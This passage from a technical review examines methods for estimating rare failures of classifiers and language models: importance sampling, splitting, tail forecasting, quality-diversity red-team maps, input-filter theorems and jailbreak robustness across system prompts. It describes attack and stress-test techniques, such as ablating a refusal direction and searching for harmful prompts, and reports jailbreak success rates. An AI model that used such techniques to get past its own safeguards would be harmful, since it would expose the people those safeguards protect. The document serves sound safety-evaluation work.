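That experiment measured an MNIST network's robustness on 50 images at several points while the network was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value. Robustness to changes of up to 0.2 improved, but robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds of training. Simply counting the images with a failure could easily hide this trend.

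They also compared splitting with a method that can prove that no failure exists within the allowed change. The proof method gives a lower limit on the share of completely robust images, because it may fail to prove that a robust image is robust. Splitting gives an upper limit, because some failures may be too rare for it to find.

An image can have failures even when the probability of hitting one at random is below 3 in 10¹⁰⁹. With 256 brightness levels and changes of up to 0.1 in each of 784 pixel values, a share that small could include more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different images. An attacker might find one of them, even though random noise never will. Webb and colleagues therefore recommend their measure for inputs that arise by chance, and note that the distance to the nearest failure may matter more when there is a capable attacker.

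### Simulated vehicles and other slow tests

Splitting can also be used to test a system in a simulator, where the input is everything the simulator draws at random, such as sensor noise and the behaviour of other road users. For a simulated car, the score could be the smallest distance to any obstacle during the drive. But some kinds of collision may give less warning than others. A car might often come close to parked vehicles without hitting them, yet there might be little warning before it hits a pedestrian who steps into the road. The samples could then concentrate on the less dangerous situation, as in Breitung's example.

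Rare-event simulation can miss failures entirely even when a model has only three inputs. Kinnear and DiazDelaO studied a model of a vehicle's suspension and defined failure as poor road-holding, which has a probability of 1.32 in a million. A standard method similar to splitting, but with gradual rather than sharp thresholds, found no failures in any of 100 runs, each using about 16,500 evaluations. Their own method estimated the probability at 1.42 in a million with about 2,200 evaluations.

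Many simulations are also slow. Bect and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure probability of one in 1,000 to within 10% by plain sampling would take almost two years if each test took ten minutes. Their method reduces this time by combining splitting with a Gaussian process that acts as a fast substitute for the simulation, as Gouda and colleagues later did. These methods can miss a failure region either because the samples never reach it or because the substitute wrongly predicts that the inputs there are safe.

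## Estimates of rare failures in language models

A language model's failures can be rare in two ways. The model may fail reliably on prompts that hardly anyone sends, or it may occasionally give a harmful answer to a prompt that people send every day. Image classifiers have only the first problem, because they always give the same image the same label. Testers of language models have to distinguish the probability of drawing a bad prompt from the probability of drawing a bad answer to a given prompt.

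### Two models with the same failure rate

Suppose users choose from 10,000 equally likely prompts. Model A always fails on one of them and never on the others. Model B has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on any given prompt. Both have an overall failure probability of 0.01%, so a tester who sends 10,000 random prompts has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure with either model.

If the tester repeats a prompt that has just caused a failure, model A fails again every time, while model B fails again only 0.01% of the time. The developer can therefore make model A safe by blocking a single prompt, but no prompt filter helps with model B, so the developer has to check its answers or retrain it. An attacker who resends one harmful request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer from model B, whereas resending makes no difference with model A.

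To calculate this repeat rate for any model, let p be the per-prompt failure probability of a randomly drawn prompt. Its average, E[p], is the overall failure probability. Two independent answers to the same prompt both fail with probability p², so across random prompts this happens with probability E[p²]. Dividing by the probability that the first answer fails gives

repeat rate = E[p²] / E[p].

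For model A, E[p²] and E[p] are both one in 10,000, so the repeat rate is 100%. Model B has the same E[p], but its E[p²] is one in 100 million, so its repeat rate is 0.01%. The repeat rate is never below the overall failure probability, and the two are equal only if every prompt is equally risky.

| Model | Which prompts fail | Overall failure probability | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One prompt always fails | 0.01% | 100% |
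| B | Every prompt fails once in 10,000 tries | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| C | 100 prompts fail 1% of the time | 0.01% | 1% |
| D | One prompt fails half the time, the rest once in 20,000 tries | 0.01% | 25% |

Model D shows why testers should also look at each failing prompt separately. Half of its failures come from the one risky prompt and recur half the time, while the rest come from the other prompts and almost never recur.

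The formula applies only to failures found by random sampling. Attackers look for prompts that fail often, so the failures they find tend to recur more than typical ones.

### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small tests to predict the failures of a model that receives many more prompts. They had a Claude model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They then measured per-prompt failure probabilities in three ways:

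- The probability that the model answers with one particular harmful sentence. A single run of the model gives this number, but it leaves out every other wording of the same information.
- The probability of a key word in that sentence, given the prompt and the words before it. This is just as cheap to calculate, but it describes a real attack only if the attacker can write the start of the model's answer.
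- The share of sampled answers that contain the key word. This is closest to the actual risk, but it requires many answers per prompt.

Let Q(n) be the per-prompt failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it roughly follows a power law:

−log Q(n) ≈ C n⁻ᵏ.

They fit C and k to the ten riskiest prompts in a test and extend the curve to larger n. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard distributions. The power law holds if the largest values of −log(−log p) follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

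Q(n) is the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Suppose Q(1,000) is 10⁻¹⁰ and −log Q(n) halves whenever n grows tenfold. Then one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁵, one in 100,000 above 0.3%, and one in a million above 5.6%. The model would look almost perfectly safe in a test with 1,000 prompts, but a million users would probably include someone whose prompt fails at least one time in 18.

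In this example, about 90% of the overall risk comes from the riskiest 0.001% of prompts. The average failure probability in a test of 1,000 prompts would typically be more than 100,000 times too low.

If the power law holds for all large n, it also determines the repeat rate, which is 2^(−1/k). This is because squaring p doubles −log p, which is equivalent to dividing n by 2^(1/k). In the example the repeat rate is 10%, even though the overall failure probability is about three in 10 million. The risk is more concentrated in a few prompts when the highest probabilities rise faster with n.

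Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities, which differ in whether they distinguish models A and B.

| Quantity | Model A | Model B | Average error of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest per-prompt failure probability among 10,000 random prompts | 100% in 63% of samples, otherwise 0 | 0.01% | factor of 50 |
| Share of prompts that fail more than half the time | 0.01% | 0 | factor of 6 to 7 |
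| Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 answers | 63% | 63% | factor of 20 |

The errors in the table come from the first two ways of measuring p, and from forecasts for up to 500,000 prompts based on tests of 100 to 1,000. A factor of 50 is small compared with the range of the true values, which spanned tens of orders of magnitude. For the highest probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. A simpler method that fits a normal distribution to −log(−log p) for all the tested prompts forecast too low a value 72% of the time.

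In a smaller experiment with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average factor of only 1.5. In three quarters of cases, they were right about whether that probability would exceed 50%.

These forecasts assume that prompts riskier than those tested follow the same curve. This assumption fails for Model A. A test of 1,000 random prompts misses the model's one bad prompt 90% of the time, and every measured probability is then zero, so there is no curve to extrapolate. The same could happen with a real model that behaves safely unless a prompt contains some unusual phrase. Jones and colleagues also assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and they did not study attackers who adapt.

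Even an accurate forecast doesn't show how the risky prompts are related. If one prompt in 100,000 fails often, a service that receives a billion prompts will receive about 10,000 such prompts. Q(n) would be the same whether they were all versions of one request or had nothing in common.

### Sampling answers from an altered model

Measuring a small p for each prompt takes many answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with importance sampling, using a deliberately unsafe version of the model:

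1. Compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the averages gives a direction linked to refusal.
2. Partly remove this direction while the model runs, so that it refuses less often.
3. Sample answers from the altered model. To keep them close to what the original would write, blend the two models' word probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few words.
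4. Weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probabilities under the original and altered models, as usual in importance sampling.

The estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from plain sampling would contain no failure 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues also measured how risk varies across the 313 forbidden requests in StrongREJECT, a standard collection. They used no jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's refusals. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most probable next word, then sampled 10,000 answers at random.

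| Model | Requests where the single answer was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These models fail readily on a few requests, fail once in hundreds or thousands of tries on many more, and may never fail on some, so they resemble neither A nor B. The number of answers sampled per request can change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after 1,000 answers per request.

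Errors by the program that judges the answers could make a safe model look like model B. If the program wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that such errors are not the main explanation. If errors are equally likely for every request, the program wrongly flags at most about two in 100,000 of that model's answers. It might make more errors on other models' answers, so testers should still read the ones it flags.

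Rewording a request had a large effect on the probability of failure. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had a failure probability of about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest paraphrase. That paraphrase alone raises the average over all 25 to at least 0.76%, about 8,000 times the figure for the original, so a tester who sampled only the original wording would have badly underestimated the risk from paraphrases.

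This example compares the original request with the riskiest of 25 paraphrases, so it overstates the typical difference. The very low estimates are also hard to check. For another request, the estimate for Phi-4 was five in a trillion, based on 1,000 answers from the altered model. If the altered model rarely writes the harmful answers that the original model is most likely to give, the estimate can be far too low without any warning. Some of the gaps between paraphrases could therefore be estimation errors. The high estimates are more reliable, because plain sampling on the riskiest paraphrases produced harmful answers after fewer tries.

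Angell and colleagues then used the results for 30% of the paraphrases to accurately predict the highest risk among the other 70%. But they split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request usually appeared in both groups. Predicting the risk of entirely new requests would be harder.

### Searching for rare prompts

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the other source of rarity, the prompt. They always took the model's most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so whether the model failed depended only on the prompt.

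Wu and Hilton counted it as a failure when the model produced one chosen token. They drew prompts of 21 to 34 random tokens from eight distributions, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. Using 4.3 billion random prompts, they measured the probabilities of the chosen tokens, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. They then tested whether estimators could recover these probabilities with only about 65,000 runs of the model.

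Two of the estimators search for prompts that trigger the target token, then reweight them as in importance sampling. One calculates which tokens in each position make the target more likely, and draws those more often. The other changes a prompt one token at a time in a Markov chain that favours prompts closer to triggering the target. The second did better on the larger models, probably because it can find combinations of tokens that trigger the target only together.

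A third estimator does not need a prompt that triggers the failure. It records the model's last internal activations on ordinary random prompts and splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how often the target token would be the model's most likely output. With 65,000 prompts, this would give about 4 billion combinations. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

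Both searches were more accurate on average than this extrapolation, and all three beat plain sampling. The models had one to four layers, far fewer than a modern chatbot has.

### Why an unsuccessful search returns zero

In importance sampling, only failures add to the estimate, so if a search finds no failing prompt, the estimate is zero whether the failure region has a probability of one in a billion or does not exist.

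As with splitting, the estimates can still be correct on average, because the few runs that reach the region overestimate its probability and offset the runs that miss it. If the region is hard to find, a tester who runs the search only a few times will probably get only estimates of zero.

A search that finds no failures is also weaker evidence of a low failure rate than plain sampling that finds none. If N random prompts pass, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/N on the failure probability. A search gives no such limit, because it may have missed the failure region entirely. The tester can restore a limit by drawing some of the prompts from the original distribution. If half of the N prompts come from there, the limit is about 6/N, twice what plain sampling would give with N prompts.

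Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem with SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits. Finding a text that produces one chosen string is computationally infeasible, so a search would find none and give an estimated probability of zero. But since the output behaves like a random string, the probability of getting the chosen string is easy to estimate at 2⁻²⁵⁶.

Extrapolation can make the opposite mistake and assign a positive probability to a failure that no prompt can trigger. It can also miss a failure that depends on a part of the model that ordinary prompts never activate. Neither approach can reliably distinguish a tiny failure region from no failure region.

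### Splitting among internal activations

Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that input searches often returned zero for the rarest tokens. They also criticise how Wu and Hilton dealt with zeros. Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring the estimators, using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not know in practice.

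Parulekar and Liu's own method applies splitting to activations instead of prompts. It first fits a distribution to the activations that ordinary prompts produce, allowing for more extreme values than a normal distribution. The score is the target token's margin over the highest-scoring other token. Unlike text, activations are continuous, so samples can move towards failure in small steps.

When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, this method was more accurate than extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer model. Extrapolation did better when underestimates carried a larger penalty, because it tended to overestimate the probability of the rarest events. A tester who mainly wants to avoid missing a danger might therefore prefer extrapolation.

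The true probabilities in this comparison are uncertain too. An event with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion random prompts, so its measured probability has a relative error of about 48%.

Both activation methods may count activations that no real text can produce. Even when a matching prompt exists, the methods do not reveal it, so the tester cannot read it or run it again. Two prompts with similar final activations may also share little wording. A cluster of failing activations is therefore weak evidence of a failure region among prompts.

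### Estimators published since August 2026

Several new methods estimate the probability of a rare answer to one fixed prompt. Failing answers can form separate groups, because a model may reach the same harmful result in very different ways. An estimator that misses one of these groups usually underestimates the probability.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues train a copy of the model to fail more often and then use it for importance sampling. The training needs no examples of failure because it increases a related signal, such as the probability of a relevant word, while a penalty keeps the copy close to the original. When the event was a certain token appearing in the answer, with a probability between one in a billion and one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training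 included. When each estimate used 128 answers from GPT-2 Small, about 95% of estimates were within a factor of 16 of the true value.

The method becomes less reliable if the copy gives too little probability to some failing answers. An answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so small differences compound over a long answer. If the original model gives each token of a 100-token answer 10% more probability than the copy does, the answer's weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. The copy will rarely produce such an answer, but a single one can dominate the estimate. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights cannot guarantee that the copy covers failures it has never produced. Their largest model had about 2.6 billion parameters.

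Yang and colleagues also tested a method by Dorman and colleagues (2026), which changes an answer step by step in a Markov chain guided by a score. It found no failures when the true probability of failure was below about one in 100,000. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the changes, which makes isolated groups of failing answers hard to reach.

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo trains a function to predict which unfinished answers are likely to end in failure, then uses it to steer generation towards them. The standard training method needs examples of failure, which are hard to obtain when failures are rare. A multilevel version appeared in August 2026, and most of its team later developed a method that needs no training.

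*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that generates many answers at once and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It then copies answers in small groups and drops some from large ones, adjusting their weights so that each group keeps its total probability. It first groups answers by the model's internal activations, and later by how harmful the text already is. All the words come from the original model, so the estimate is correct on average however the answers are grouped.

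In a test with a small story-writing model, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling, but a version that grouped answers only by harmfulness was less efficient. The average of 40 estimates from the more efficient versions came within about 4% of the reference value, compared with 11% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo and 35% for the method of Angell and colleagues.

This ranking could be due to chance. The reference value comes from only about 13 failures in a million plain draws, so its relative error is about 28%. The individual estimates also varied so much that even an average of 40 of them has an error of about 25%.

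On Llama-3.1-8B, weighted ensemble sampling had average errors of 14% to 26% for three kinds of harmful request, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. Two of the three kinds had failure probabilities of 2.6% and 3.8%, which are not very rare, and plain sampling with the same 1,024 answers per estimate would have varied about as little. Weighted ensemble sampling had a clear advantage over plain sampling only for the third kind, where the failure probability was 0.25%.

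Testers can also reuse the answers if they change the definition of failure. Liu and colleagues lowered the cutoff for toxicity until failures were about seven times as common. The versions that group by activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference value using the reused answers, while the two rival methods were about 60% off.

### Keeping the results for each prompt

Model A and model B have the same overall failure probability, 0.01%, so even a perfect estimate of it would not distinguish them. Testers can use these methods to learn whether failures are isolated or form broad regions only if they record each prompt's text and how often the model failed on it.

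To estimate the repeat rate from such records, a tester needs at least two answers per prompt. Squaring each prompt's measured failure share overstates the rate on average. Suppose a tester samples 100 answers to each of model B's 10,000 prompts. About 100 prompts will fail once, each with a measured share of 1%, and the repeat rate will appear to be about 1% instead of 0.01%. Counting pairs of answers avoids this error. If f of a prompt's k answers fail, the share of pairs in which both fail is f(f − 1)/(k(k − 1)), which equals p² on average. The mean of this share over all prompts estimates E[p²].

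A high repeat rate shows that individual prompts fail reliably, but not that similar prompts fail too. To test whether similar prompts fail, the tester can run a random paraphrase of the prompt instead of repeating it. This measures the local failure rate around a typical failure.

| Which prompts fail | Failure rate on repeating the prompt | Failure rate on a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| One wording of a request, always | 100% | 0% |
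| Every wording of a request, always | 100% | 100% |
| Every wording of a request, 5% of the time | 5% | 5% |
| Every prompt, once in 10,000 tries | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The first row shows an isolated failure, and the second shows a failure region that covers a whole request. The third row also shows a broad weakness, but it can look like a few isolated failures if the tester samples too few answers.

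A tester can't tell from either rate how many separate regions of failure there are, just as they can't from sampling around an image. To find out, they have to compare the failing prompts with each other, for example by placing them on a map.

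## Maps of failures across the prompts of language models

Testers can map a language model's failures by sorting prompts into a grid according to a few of their properties and colouring each cell to show how badly the model behaves there. A large block of failing cells can come from either a broad region of failure or rare, scattered failures, because the usual search method keeps only the worst prompt it finds in each cell.

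### Keeping the worst prompt in each cell

An ordinary attack search tends to return many versions of whichever attack works best. Quality-diversity search looks for the worst failure of every kind instead. Munshi and colleagues used a version called MAP-Elites, with two descriptive scales. One rates how indirectly a prompt asks for something, and the other rates how much authority the prompt claims. Each scale runs from 0 to 1 in 25 steps, which gives 625 cells. The search works as follows:

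1. Rate 100 starting prompts on both scales and place each in its cell.
2. Pick a filled cell at random, alter its prompt, rate the new version and send it to the model.
3. Have two judge models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, score the answer for ten kinds of harm, and keep the highest score.
4. Put the new prompt in its cell if the cell is empty or holds a prompt with a lower score.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the model has answered 15,000 altered prompts.

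A cell counts as failing if its score is above 0.5.

| Model | Filled cells | Failing cells | Share of filled cells that fail | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 394 | 370 | 93.9% | 0.93 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 227 | 146 | 64.3% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 452 | 0 | 0% | 0.47 |

Munshi and colleagues conclude that failures form extended regions rather than isolated points.

### How scattered failures can fill a map

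Suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts, scattered at random. With 15,000 queries spread evenly over 625 cells, each cell gets 24 queries. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%, so the map would show failures in about 71% of its cells even though 95% of the prompts in every cell pass.

All the tries in the real experiment landed in the filled cells, so each filled cell received more than 24. Llama-3-8B's cells averaged about 38 tries, so scattered failures at a rate of 7% would be enough to mark 94% of them as failing. GPT-OSS-20B's cells averaged about 67 tries, so a rate of 1.5% would be enough to mark 64%. The true failure rates may be far higher, especially for Llama-3-8B, but the shares of failing cells are not enough to tell.

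Random prompts show the same problem. Munshi and colleagues sent 15,000 of them to Llama-3-8B. The prompts filled only 33 cells, an average of about 455 per cell, and 30 of those cells failed. If the prompts were spread evenly, a failure rate of 0.5% per prompt would be enough to produce that result.

The share of failing cells also depends on the search. The team tested GPT-OSS-20B with several other methods, each limited to 15,000 queries.

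| Search method | Filled cells | Failing cells | Share of filled cells that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 227 | 146 | 64% |
| TAP, which explores a branching tree of prompts | 160 | 68 | 43% |
| PAIR, which repeatedly refines a prompt | 395 | 73 | 18% |
| GCG, which uses the model's gradients | 217 | 0 | 0% |
| Random prompts | 5 | 3 | 60% |

All five maps show the same model. PAIR filled 322 cells without finding a failure in them, but a reader who saw only the first map would think most of the grid was dangerous.

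The settings for MAP-Elites also include an "empty-cell quality threshold" of 0.05. If this is the lowest score at which a prompt can fill an empty cell, then cells where every answer was completely safe stay blank and are left out of the calculation. Of all 625 cells, 59% failed for Llama-3-8B and 23% for GPT-OSS-20B.

A single run can be unreliable too. The team mapped five more models three times each, with 3,000 queries per run. Across runs, Mistral Large 3 averaged 146 failing cells with a standard deviation of 77, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 95 with a standard deviation of 1.7.

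Keeping the worst result makes a map without failures more informative. For GPT-5-Mini, the search tried to find a failing cell in every part of the grid and found none. This is better evidence of safety than the same number of ordinary prompts would give, but only for the kinds of prompts that the search could write.

### Neighbouring cells and neighbouring prompts

The two scales don't measure what a prompt asks for, so adjacent failing cells might not form a failure region among prompts, even if most prompts in each cell failed. One cell may hold a request about malware while the next holds a request for medical misinformation. Two versions of the same request may also lie far apart because one is direct and the other indirect.

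Shihab and Afrin (2026) point out the same problem in their own maps in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They searched for edits that make a correct mathematical solution wrong but raise its score from a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. Their grid had five types of edit and five sizes, and two edits in one cell could still differ greatly in meaning. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids descriptive scales and groups prompts by the similarity of their text.

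The maps of Munshi and colleagues contain some information about related prompts. Half of the search's alterations shift a prompt along one of the two scales, so neighbouring cells often hold descendants of the same prompt. If the team published each prompt's ancestry, readers could check how often a failing prompt's descendants also failed. However, once a failing prompt occupies a cell, the search alters it repeatedly, so a feature that made it fail can spread across the map through its descendants.

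The scores can also change abruptly between cells. In a later map of GPT-3.5 Turbo, described below, the steepest slope was 23.6. Cells are 0.04 wide, so the scores of two adjacent cells differed by about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means an almost perfectly safe answer was next to an extremely harmful one.

Some of the pattern on the maps may come from how GPT-5-Mini rated the prompts. Munshi and colleagues found narrow horizontal bands where scores change abruptly. For Llama-3-8B, these were safe corridors at authority ratings of about 0.35, 0.55 and 0.80. The researchers suggest that models recognise authority at certain thresholds. But language models often give round numbers. If GPT-5-Mini usually rated in steps of 0.05, hardly any prompts would land in the rows from 0.36 to 0.40, 0.56 to 0.60 and 0.76 to 0.80, so those rows would look safe or stay empty.

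Rounding would also help explain why certain cells fail in every model. Twenty-eight cells failed in all five additional models, whereas placing each model's failures independently at random would give fewer than one. None of the 12 worst is in a row or column that rounded ratings would miss. The same cells may simply have received the most tries each time. Rounding can't be the whole explanation, because ratings in steps of 0.05 can reach only 441 cells and the search filled 452 for GPT-5-Mini. Rounding on both scales should also have produced vertical corridors. A tester could check for rounding by having several models rate the same prompts on a finer scale.

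### What a filled grid can guarantee

Shihab and Afrin prove that repairing the failures in a given share of cells, such as 96%, does not guarantee removing the same share of the worst-case danger, because the worst failure may be in a cell that the search missed. In a simulated grid of 576 cells with known severities, they repaired every cell that the search had reached.

| Share of cells repaired | Worst remaining severity, as a share of the original worst |
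|---|---|
| 29% | 100% |
| 55% | 95% |
| 82% | 95% |
| 96% | 62% |
| 99.8% | 15% |

The share of repaired cells limits how many cells can still be dangerous, but limiting the severity of the worst remaining failure takes more information. Suppose every possible failure lies within a distance r of some tested example, severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, and no tested example has a severity above ε after the repair. The worst remaining severity is then at most ε + Lr. For text, r and L are hard to establish because testers would need a distance measure that accounts for everything relevant about a prompt.

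### A ceiling at exactly 0.50

GPT-5-Mini's scores averaged 0.47 and never exceeded 0.50, which Munshi and colleagues describe as moderate deviation with a hard ceiling. The ceiling probably comes from how they combine the judges' outputs. Each judge votes safe or unsafe and gives a confidence score from 0 to 1. According to the published settings, votes and confidence scores each make up half of the total.

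| Votes | Confidence scores | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Both safe | 1 and 1 | 0.50 |
| One unsafe | 1 and 0 | 0.50 |
| One unsafe | 1 and 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Both unsafe | 1 and 1 | 1 |

An answer that neither judge votes unsafe can't score above 0.50, whatever the confidence scores, and failure starts just above 0.50. A special safety mechanism therefore isn't needed to explain GPT-5-Mini's ceiling of 0.50. GPT-OSS-20B, which failed often under other searches, also peaked at exactly 0.5 in the GCG search.

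The average of 0.47 is harder to interpret. If neither judge voted unsafe, their confidence scores averaged 0.94. Those scores may express each judge's confidence in its own verdict, in which case a score of 0.47 means that the answer is almost certainly safe. Or the judges may often have disagreed, with one of them considering many of the answers harmful.

The available evidence is mixed. A later run with only one judge also peaked at exactly 0.50, and a single judge can't produce a split vote. But the cells that random prompts filled averaged only 0.29, even though the judges should have been at least as confident that those answers were safe. The individual votes would settle the question. Under either interpretation, the map kept no GPT-5-Mini answer that both judges voted unsafe with any confidence.

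### Can an input filter remove a failure region?

An input filter rewrites prompts before they reach the model. Munshi and colleagues argue that continuous filters, which give similar prompts similar rewrites, can't remove failure regions. Their argument rests on a theorem in *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026). The theorem applies to a connected space of prompts, some safe and some unsafe, and a continuous filter that leaves every safe prompt unchanged. Under these conditions, at least one prompt with a score exactly at the threshold between safe and unsafe must also pass through unchanged. Some prompt at the threshold has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it, and because the filter leaves those unchanged, continuity requires it to leave the threshold prompt unchanged too.

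The team checked the proofs by computer, so the theorem is correct, but it is weaker than the claim about regions. Suppose each prompt is a number x from 0 to 1, its score is also x, and scores above 0.5 count as failures. A filter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and replaces each failing x with 1 − x is continuous and turns every failure into a safe prompt. Only the prompt 0.5 still scores at the threshold, and it isn't a failure under the definition used for the maps.

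A second theorem guarantees that some failures survive, on the further condition that the score rises from the boundary with a slope G greater than ℓ(K + 1). K is the largest factor by which the filter stretches the distance between two prompts, and ℓ is the fastest rate at which the score changes between a prompt and its rewrite. Bhatt and colleagues note that the condition can't hold if ℓ is as large as L, the steepest slope anywhere on the surface. In the numerical example, G, K and ℓ are all 1, so ℓ(K + 1) is 2 and the condition fails.

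The guarantees are empty with the constants reported for real filters. Munshi and colleagues give L as 6.75 and K as 13 to 23. Under the theorem, the filtered score at a distance d from the unchanged boundary point is at least 0.5 − LKd. With K at 13, this lower bound falls to zero at a distance of 0.006, about a seventh of a cell's width. One cell away, it is −3.0, or −5.7 with K at 23. Scores can't be negative, so no experiment on this grid could violate the bound.

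The reported margin of 0.375 doesn't help. If ℓ equals L, the second theorem protects a failing point 0.375 above the threshold only when it lies within 0.004 of the boundary point. But a surface with a maximum slope of 6.75 can rise that much only over a distance of at least 0.056, so no such point exists.

### Filters in tests

Bhatt and colleagues tested the second theorem on a new map of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 82 filled cells, 66 of them failing. They first used a filter that changes nothing, so all 66 cells kept failing. They then simulated filters that move prompts towards safer cells.

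| Greatest distance the filter can move a prompt | Failing cells left |
|---|---|
| No movement | 66 |
| 1 cell | 55 |
| 3 cells | 29 |
| 5 cells | 3 |
| 8 cells | 0 |

The last filter removed every failure on the map. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to continuous filters and these filters jump between cells. The team also built a smooth filter that met the theorem's condition. It moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would make them safer, and 68 cells failed afterwards, of which the theorem had predicted three.

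Munshi and colleagues tried three kinds of filter on Llama-3-8B and measured how many of its failing cells still failed:

- With a perplexity filter, which screens for text that a language model finds improbable, 76.5% did.
- With a filter that paraphrases prompts, 70.0% did.
- With a "constitutional" filter, probably one that rewrites prompts according to written principles, 27.3% did.

The filters left many failures, but these results don't show that continuity was the reason. A perplexity filter that blocks prompts above a cutoff isn't continuous, and a paraphraser changes safe prompts too. The theorem also doesn't explain why one filter removed so many more failures than another.

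The survival rates may understate the filters' effect, because a cell survives if a single prompt in it still fails. Suppose 7% of prompts fail, scattered across the map, and a filter reduces this to 3%. If the tester again keeps the worst of 38 tries per cell, 69% of the cells would still fail, even though the filter stopped more than half of the failures.

The condition that the prompt space is connected is also doubtful for text, because prompts are separate points. Bhatt and colleagues give an example with two separate prompts, one safe and one unsafe, in which a filter meets every requirement by replacing the unsafe prompt with the safe one. They also prove that any filter that makes all prompts safe while leaving safe ones unchanged must turn two different prompts into the same one. This isn't a defect, since such a filter works by replacing unsafe prompts with safe ones.

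### Rewording a prompt

Varying one request at a time, as Kelly et al. and Angell et al. did, tests how broad a failure is more directly than a map does, because the meaning stays nearly fixed.

Anonto and colleagues studied refusals of harmless requests. They took 2,000 prompts from three existing collections and had five paraphrases written for each. They kept a paraphrase only if its embedding was similar enough to the original's, its wording was different enough, and safety classifiers gave it a middling risk score. They then tested nine models, always taking the most probable answer so that randomness could not make a refusal look isolated.

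The published numbers don't show how often a model that refuses a prompt also refuses a paraphrase of it, because the index of local contradiction compares refused prompts only with accepted ones. The results for each group of paraphrases would show this.

The cutoff for severe cases also exaggerates differences between models. Mistral 7B's share of severe cases was about a hundred times Qwen 3 8B's, but their average index values were 0.737 and 0.670. The cutoff is 0.75, just above Mistral's average, so many of Mistral's refusals exceed it and almost none of Qwen's do. The difference between the models is real, at about two standard deviations, but much smaller than the shares of severe cases make it look.

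Anonto and colleagues also report that refusals of low-risk prompts contradict nearby acceptances more often than refusals of risky-looking prompts do (59% of about 32 refusals, compared with 28% of about 18). In another group of low-risk paraphrases, which were more heavily reworded, the rate was 27% of about 11 refusals, so the amount of rewording may matter more than the risk.

### Changing the context around a prompt

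A prompt's neighbours also include the same prompt in other contexts. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept each attack the same and changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. They used no system prompt in one condition and five ordinary personality descriptions in the others. They tested seven open models with three attack methods on 50 harmful requests.

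With one attack, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests when it had no personality description and 58% when it had one of the descriptions. With another attack, Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell from 54% without a description to 2% with one. Without any attack, every model refused every request in every condition.

In the second result, 27 of the 50 attacks worked without a personality and only one worked with the safest personality, so at most one of the 27 failures (4%) survived the change. These failures are nearly isolated with respect to that change of context. By contrast, one attack succeeded on 48 of 50 requests (96%) with Vicuna-7B, and on at least 94% under every personality, so at least 45 of those 48 failures must have survived any single change of personality.

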